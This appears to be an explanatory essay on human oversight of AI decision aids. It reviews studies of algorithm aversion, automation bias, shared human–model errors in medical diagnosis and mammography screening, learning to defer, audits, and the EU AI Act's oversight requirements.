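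The model was the better choice every time. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. The 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In all four studies that tested the effect, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it, while seeing a person's results lowered confidence in the person in only one.

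Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, its forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, which might surprise someone who had heard that thoughtful analysts built it. Participants who saw only the model's results also couldn't know that their own forecasts would be worse. Neither point justifies the reluctance to choose the model among participants who saw it outperform a person, though that reluctance was not statistically detectable in one of the four studies.

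The kind of mistake also affects trust. In target-detection experiments published in 2006, an automated aid failed either on targets that were hard to see or on ones that people could easily spot for themselves. Its failures on the easy targets undermined people's trust in it. This is the earlier inference in reverse, with failure on easy cases taken as a sign of failure on hard ones. A colleague who misses an obvious tumour will probably miss faint ones, but a model's failure on an easy case may be much weaker evidence about hard ones. For example, GPT-4o often missed the easy quiz question about the lantern but got the great majority of the others right.

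In an experiment with an aid that diagnosed faults, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that the aid's failures changed people's trust more than its correct advice did. This fits the difference between right and wrong answers in the language model survey.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. However, their changes may make good forecasts worse.

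People can also respond differently to a machine before it makes any mistake. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. The researchers sometimes gave participants false information about whether the partner was a person or a program. Programs were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew their partner was a program.

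### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias occurs when people accept a machine's output even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine doesn't report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

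Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it when their instruments contradicted it. A survey that measured only trust would have suggested that they relied on the aid too little.

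The students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid added more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events than it lost on the other 12. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the study's findings as a warning about modern cockpit design, but whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious those 12 events are.

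Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied automation bias in two-person crews and people working alone. Training people about the bias reduced errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction from the system. It didn't reduce errors of omission, where they miss something the system failed to announce, probably because there is then no instruction to check. Crews were no better than individuals at avoiding either error.

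Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, so people's own reports of whether they checked are not reliable.

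### Which conditions lead to which failure

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the true result after each practice forecast, then made a single choice with no other task to do at the same time. Skitka's students had to track a target while deciding whether to check each message, and the report mentions performance feedback only for the practice flights. People seem more likely to reject a model when they see its mistakes and have an attractive alternative, and more likely to accept its advice when they have a heavy workload and don't notice its mistakes. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish which of these conditions matters most.

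People's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they trust a model. In the forecasting studies, participants seemed more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. In the study that varied the bonus rule, participants were less likely to choose the model when the rule accepted less accurate forecasts, because they felt more confident about their own. This could help explain a pattern in earlier research. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) concludes from that research that novices tend to rely on automated systems too much and experts too little, although experienced pilots also make automation errors.

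One person could easily fail in both ways with the same language model. She might stop using it for sums after it makes a silly mistake, but keep accepting its summaries of court cases because she never sees the errors in them.

### Language models, explanations and stated confidence

Qadir and Mumtaz argue that fluent conversation makes these problems worse, because people readily credit a chatbot with understanding. They analysed 104,984 YouTube comments on AI-generated philosophical debates and human-made engineering tutorials. Trust varied with the subject, and many commenters described AI systems in human terms. Comments are evidence of attitudes, but they don't show whether people would act on a wrong answer.

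A study from the Wharton School found that students who used generative AI did better during practice, but on an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. This could also make them worse at judging a model's advice, because a student who hasn't learned a method will find it hard to notice a wrong step.

Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an explanation can describe how a system works without revealing when it will fail, and that reading it can take as long as doing the task. How much a language model's explanation helps depends largely on whether the user can check it. A user can find the wrong line in a written-out multiplication, but if the model supports an invented birthday with an invented biography, the biography only makes the answer more convincing.

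Stated confidence can help if it differs between right and wrong answers. If Marvin reported 80% confidence for every object, a worker who accepted everything would still earn nothing. If it instead reported 95% for three-quarters of the objects and 35% for the rest, and both figures were accurate, its overall accuracy would still be 80%. But a worker who accepted only the 95% answers would accept 75 out of 100 and earn an average of 3 cents on each, or 225 cents in total.

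The worker has to understand the numbers and act on them, but Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people often misinterpret probabilities. The students in Skitka's study had simpler information. They knew that their instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

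## When human oversight catches model errors

Suppose a doctor and a model each give the wrong diagnosis in 100 of the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent (κ = 0), both are wrong in 10 cases, and the doctor has the right answer in the other 90 cases that the model gets wrong. At these accuracies, the number of shared errors for any κ is

10 + 90κ

A doctor and the model would share 37 errors at κ = 0.3 and 64 at κ = 0.6. So of two equally accurate doctors, one might catch 90 of the model's errors and the other only 36.

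The formula assumes that the doctor judges each case as if she had not seen the model's answer. Suppose her κ with the model is 0, but seeing its answer makes her accept 40% of the 90 errors she would otherwise have caught. She then misses another 36 errors, for a total of 46 instead of 10. A doctor who judged independently but had a κ of 0.4 with the model would also miss 46.

A disagreement also helps only if someone can tell who is right. At κ = 0, there are 180 cases in which either the doctor or the model is wrong, but not both. If they settled each of these by tossing a coin, they would get 90 of them wrong. Adding the 10 shared errors gives 100, no better than either of them alone. Let a be the share of right advice that the doctor accepts in these disagreements, and d the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The total number of errors is

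10 + 90(1 − a) + 90d = 100 − 90(a − d)

Working together therefore reduces errors only if she accepts the model's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Teams that do worse than their better member

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

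People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64). But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Part of this loss may come from a baseline that is set too high, because when a person and a system are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment has probably been a little lucky.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

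Two tasks from one earlier study show the difference. They had the same design, and the AI was 73% accurate on both. The last column is a new calculation of the accuracy a person and the AI could have reached together if their errors had been independent and they had always chosen the right answer when only one of them had it.

| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) | Highest possible if errors are independent (%) |
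|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | 95 |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 88 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI. A checker who makes more errors than the model also has more chances to overrule a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Suppose a person is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and a model in 50, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 10 cases, only the model is wrong in 40, and only the person is wrong in 190. Even if the person corrected all 40 errors that only the model made, she would have to accept the model's answer in 79% of the 190 cases where only she was wrong, just to match the model's 50 errors.

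The results varied widely between experiments, most of which came before today's language models. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference on average. In most tasks, people chose from a fixed list of options. In the smaller number where they created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could be due to chance.

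### Where the errors came from in one experiment

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer of a language model that searches medical texts and cites them, and they could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

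The published counts for the 736 decisions are enough to reconstruct how far the errors overlapped:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

If the model's and the physicians' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions rather than 44. This gives a κ of about 0.14, so most of the model's errors were ones the physicians might have caught. The model was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians got right with its help. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have reached 94%.

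When only the physician was right at first, physicians gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%), close to the 40% in the opening example. When only the model was right, they accepted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). So a was well above d, and the advice helped. Rejecting right advice led to 61 of the 128 wrong final answers, while accepting wrong advice led to 17. Physicians made these two errors at similar rates, but cases where only the model was right were much more common, so there was more right advice to reject.

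Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The groups were small, and physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, citations evidently don't protect people from a wrong answer if the sources seem to support it.

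### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with a program's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The study used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts.

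The program ranked patients by risk more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions but didn't become more accurate on average. Access to clinical history, which the program didn't have, did make their estimates more accurate, reducing the average distance from the experts' verdict by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the program lacked, and a statistical formula that combined both sources did better than the program alone.

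The predictions had both good and bad effects, which the average obscured. They helped when they ruled out a disease with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed the judgment of those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained these results. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The program analyses the same shadow and also predicts 80%. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both estimates rest entirely on the shadow, the prediction adds no information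 and she should stay at 80%.

Overlap also matters because agreement between two readers, even reasonable ones, is weaker evidence than it seems if they rely on the same cue. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the program's advice too little weight would only reduce its benefit, whereas ignoring the overlap can make the advice harmful.

### Trials of doctors with language models

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2024 trial that tested doctors' diagnostic reasoning with and without GPT-4. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors with ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the trial had 50 doctors, who each had an hour for up to six written cases.

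Results have improved since then. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two workflows, in which a language model gave its opinion either before or after the doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both led to better diagnoses than ordinary resources did, but neither was clearly better than the model alone. It also describes meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one, although the size of the benefit varied widely and publication bias was a concern.

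These averages mix good advice with bad. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues separated the two by planting errors in some of the advice. The participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious mistakes.

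*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that doctors who received the flawed AI suggestions scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower than doctors who received good ones. The trial had no group without AI, so part of this gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not stop the errors from affecting doctors' scores.

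### A screening programme that improved

The largest trial with good results is MASAI, in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist. A person still read every image, so the program could not clear anyone by itself.

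Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with the program or by ordinary double reading, then followed them for two years. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table also includes earlier results that Sánchez reviews.

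| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers would not become much more common with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under the researchers' preset limit of 1.20, so the result rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance.

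The increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the program's group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

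Even so, the radiologists found more cancers with much less work and no detectable increase in false alarms. This is a better result than we would expect from the chest X-ray experiment, possibly because the program determined how much attention each image received, instead of only giving radiologists a number to combine with their own opinion. But the program also marked suspicious areas, and the trial doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

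### Judging before seeing the model's answer

If seeing the model's answer makes people less likely to notice its mistakes, they could record their own judgement first. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish mammography study, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the program's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. If the program's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss doubtful images, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This combination did better than conventional reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in another comparison from the same study, one radiologist and the program found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 1.04, 1.00 to 1.09).

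The model's answer also has to be independent of the doctor's. In an analysis of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, Amoei and colleagues report that the language model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who types in her own suspicion before asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same opinion in reply.

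Recording a judgement first doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In the 17 cases where Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a right answer, they had already written it down. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose sending every disagreement to a second clinician. To be fully independent, that clinician would also have to judge without knowing which answer came from the model.

This design still misses every error that the person and the model share. Shared errors may be common even when the two are otherwise very different, because some cases are hard for anyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which different programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. They also cite a 2024 study of mammograms, which found that lesions that are difficult for radiologists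 tend to be difficult for AI as well. Independent judgement also requires a person to do all the work that the model was supposed to save.

### Checking only the uncertain answers

Oversight takes less work if the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, passing the case to a person. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases in which it is least confident. A doctor who takes over those 200 cases and gets 10% of them wrong makes 20 errors. The model's other 40 errors remain, so the total falls from 100 to 60, with the doctor handling only a fifth of the cases.

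The result is much less impressive if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for her. If she gets 25% of them wrong, the total is 40 + 50 = 90 errors.

The 40 confident errors get through in both versions because no one looks at those cases. Raising the threshold would catch some of them but send her more cases. It would do little about inputs far from the training data, where a network may be highly confident and wrong. Calibration doesn't solve this either, because about 40 of 800 answers with a calibrated confidence of 95% will still be wrong.

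MASAI's rule for choosing between one reader and two has a similar limitation, although at least one person reads every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the same software on past mammograms from Norway. The software gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer would have had only one reader. A newer version improved mainly on the cancers that radiologists were already finding, giving the top score to 93.5% of those and to 44.5% of the interval cancers.

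### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of how well the person would do. It may refer a blurred image on which the doctor would only be guessing, and keep one on which she would almost certainly be right. Learning to defer is a training method that takes both into account. For each case, the system either answers or passes the case on, and the quantity to minimise is the average of

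[system answers] × [system is wrong] + [person answers] × ([person is wrong] + c)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and c is the penalty for using the person's time, measured in errors. The average is lowest if the system defers to the person exactly when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than c.

Like 0–1 loss, these brackets give a useless gradient. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by adding "defer" to the list of classes and using a version of cross-entropy. With c = 0, the loss on one case is

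−ln(probability of the correct label) − [person is right] × ln(probability of "defer")

Suppose 80% of a group of similar cases are melanoma and 20% are moles, and the doctor is right 90% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the system's probabilities for melanoma, mole and "defer" are in the proportions 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives 42% for melanoma, 11% for a mole and 47% for "defer", so the system passes these cases to the doctor. If the doctor were right only 70% of the time, melanoma would get 47% and "defer" 41%, and the system would answer "melanoma" itself.

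Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out a related rule, which uses the program's prediction to assign each case to the program, a radiologist, or a radiologist who also sees the prediction. For most cases, the best choice was either the program alone or the radiologist alone. They expect that assisted radiologists would be the best choice much more often if they learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own information. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided the work between people and AI in advance. These showed a small average gain, but the uncertainty was too large to draw a conclusion.

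Learning to defer also misses confident errors. The system estimates its own chance of being right from training cases, so it will keep an unfamiliar case that it wrongly rates as easy. It also relies on a record of people's past answers, and their abilities can change. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a system trained on the earlier results would have sent these doctors cases that they no longer handled as well.

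### Checks on the output itself

Some answers can be checked without relying on the model's confidence or on what a person would have said. A program can run generated code on examples with known results, redo a calculation, or look up whether a cited article exists. Such checks are among the few defences against confident errors. For example, searching a library catalogue would have shown that three chatbots had invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, however convincing the titles sounded.

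Checks catch only the errors they test for. Looking up a reference shows that the article exists, but not that it supports the claim. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were most easily misled when a real source seemed to support a wrong answer. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests didn't include. Many judgements, such as whether a mole is harmless, have no quick test.

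If the checker is a second language model, its errors may again overlap with those of the model it checks. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

A person or program also has to act on the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those, none of the models acted on it. A language model classified the runs. The study included only failures, so it can't show how often such evidence leads to a successful correction. But it suggests that a separate checker could catch many failures using only the existing record.

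### Audits by subgroup

Checking cases one at a time can miss a pattern that is visible only in the totals. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 20 of those errors are among the 50 patients with dark skin. Its error rate is 40% for those patients and 8.4% for everyone else, but a doctor who sees one such patient a month is unlikely to notice the difference. An audit compares the model's answers with verified diagnoses and calculates the error rate for each group. It also counts errors the model made confidently, because it doesn't select cases by the model's confidence.

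Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was already in use when an outside evaluation found that it distinguished poorly between patients who developed sepsis and those who did not, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its routine users had not noticed the problem.

Amoei and colleagues would extend the audit to clinicians. A hospital would have them diagnose a set of past cases without help, run the model on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. But κ is only about 0.10, because it also reflects the many cases in which both are right. A hospital that wants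 to know how many model errors its doctors will miss should look at the count of shared errors as well as κ.

Measuring the overlap precisely requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest accepting a model only if the whole confidence interval for the number of errors it shares with clinicians is below 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could verify the diagnosis in that many cases, let alone repeat this after every update.

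Small subgroups make this worse, since with 50 patients Hoeffding's margin for the error rate is 19 percentage points. An audit also reveals nothing about groups that nobody thought to define. It finds errors only after they have happened, so it may help later patients but not the ones in the audit.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and medicine. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the people in charge must be able to

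- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 sets out a specific checking procedure only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

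These duties do not apply yet. An amending law delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

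In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that most of them assume abilities that people have not shown in experiments, such as recognising which of an algorithm's recommendations are wrong. If people can't do this, the policies give a false sense of security. They can also make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency and the developer to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

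The evidence since 2022 partly supports him. Article 14 asks that overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness seems to offer little protection. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training, and Skitka's students knew that their instruments were more reliable than the computer aid. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists studied 50 examples of the program's output and answered questions about it before they started, but they still combined its predictions with their own judgement incorrectly.

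But people can catch some model errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected about two-thirds of the wrong advice in cases where they had first been right, and radiologists in MASAI did well when their work was organised around the program's scores. Whether oversight works seems to depend heavily on the task and the procedure, so Green's evidence is a stronger argument against a general requirement for a human overseer than against oversight itself.

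Oversight also has purposes besides catching individual errors. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person who can listen to an explanation and change the decision. An official who can't spot a system's individual mistakes may still be useful if she can switch it off, for example when complaints show that it has been rejecting a whole group of applicants. Green's objection is weaker here, because these tasks don't require anyone to predict better than the algorithm in each case. They do require real authority and enough time, which a reviewer with a few seconds per case lacks.

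In the Act's defence, Article 14 asks for effective oversight, not just a person's presence, and makes developers responsible for much of it through design. But it doesn't say how many errors an overseer should catch or how to measure this. Under Green's proposal, before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A hospital could get that evidence from a trial in which clinicians work with the model under the planned procedure, on cases that include some of its confident mistakes.
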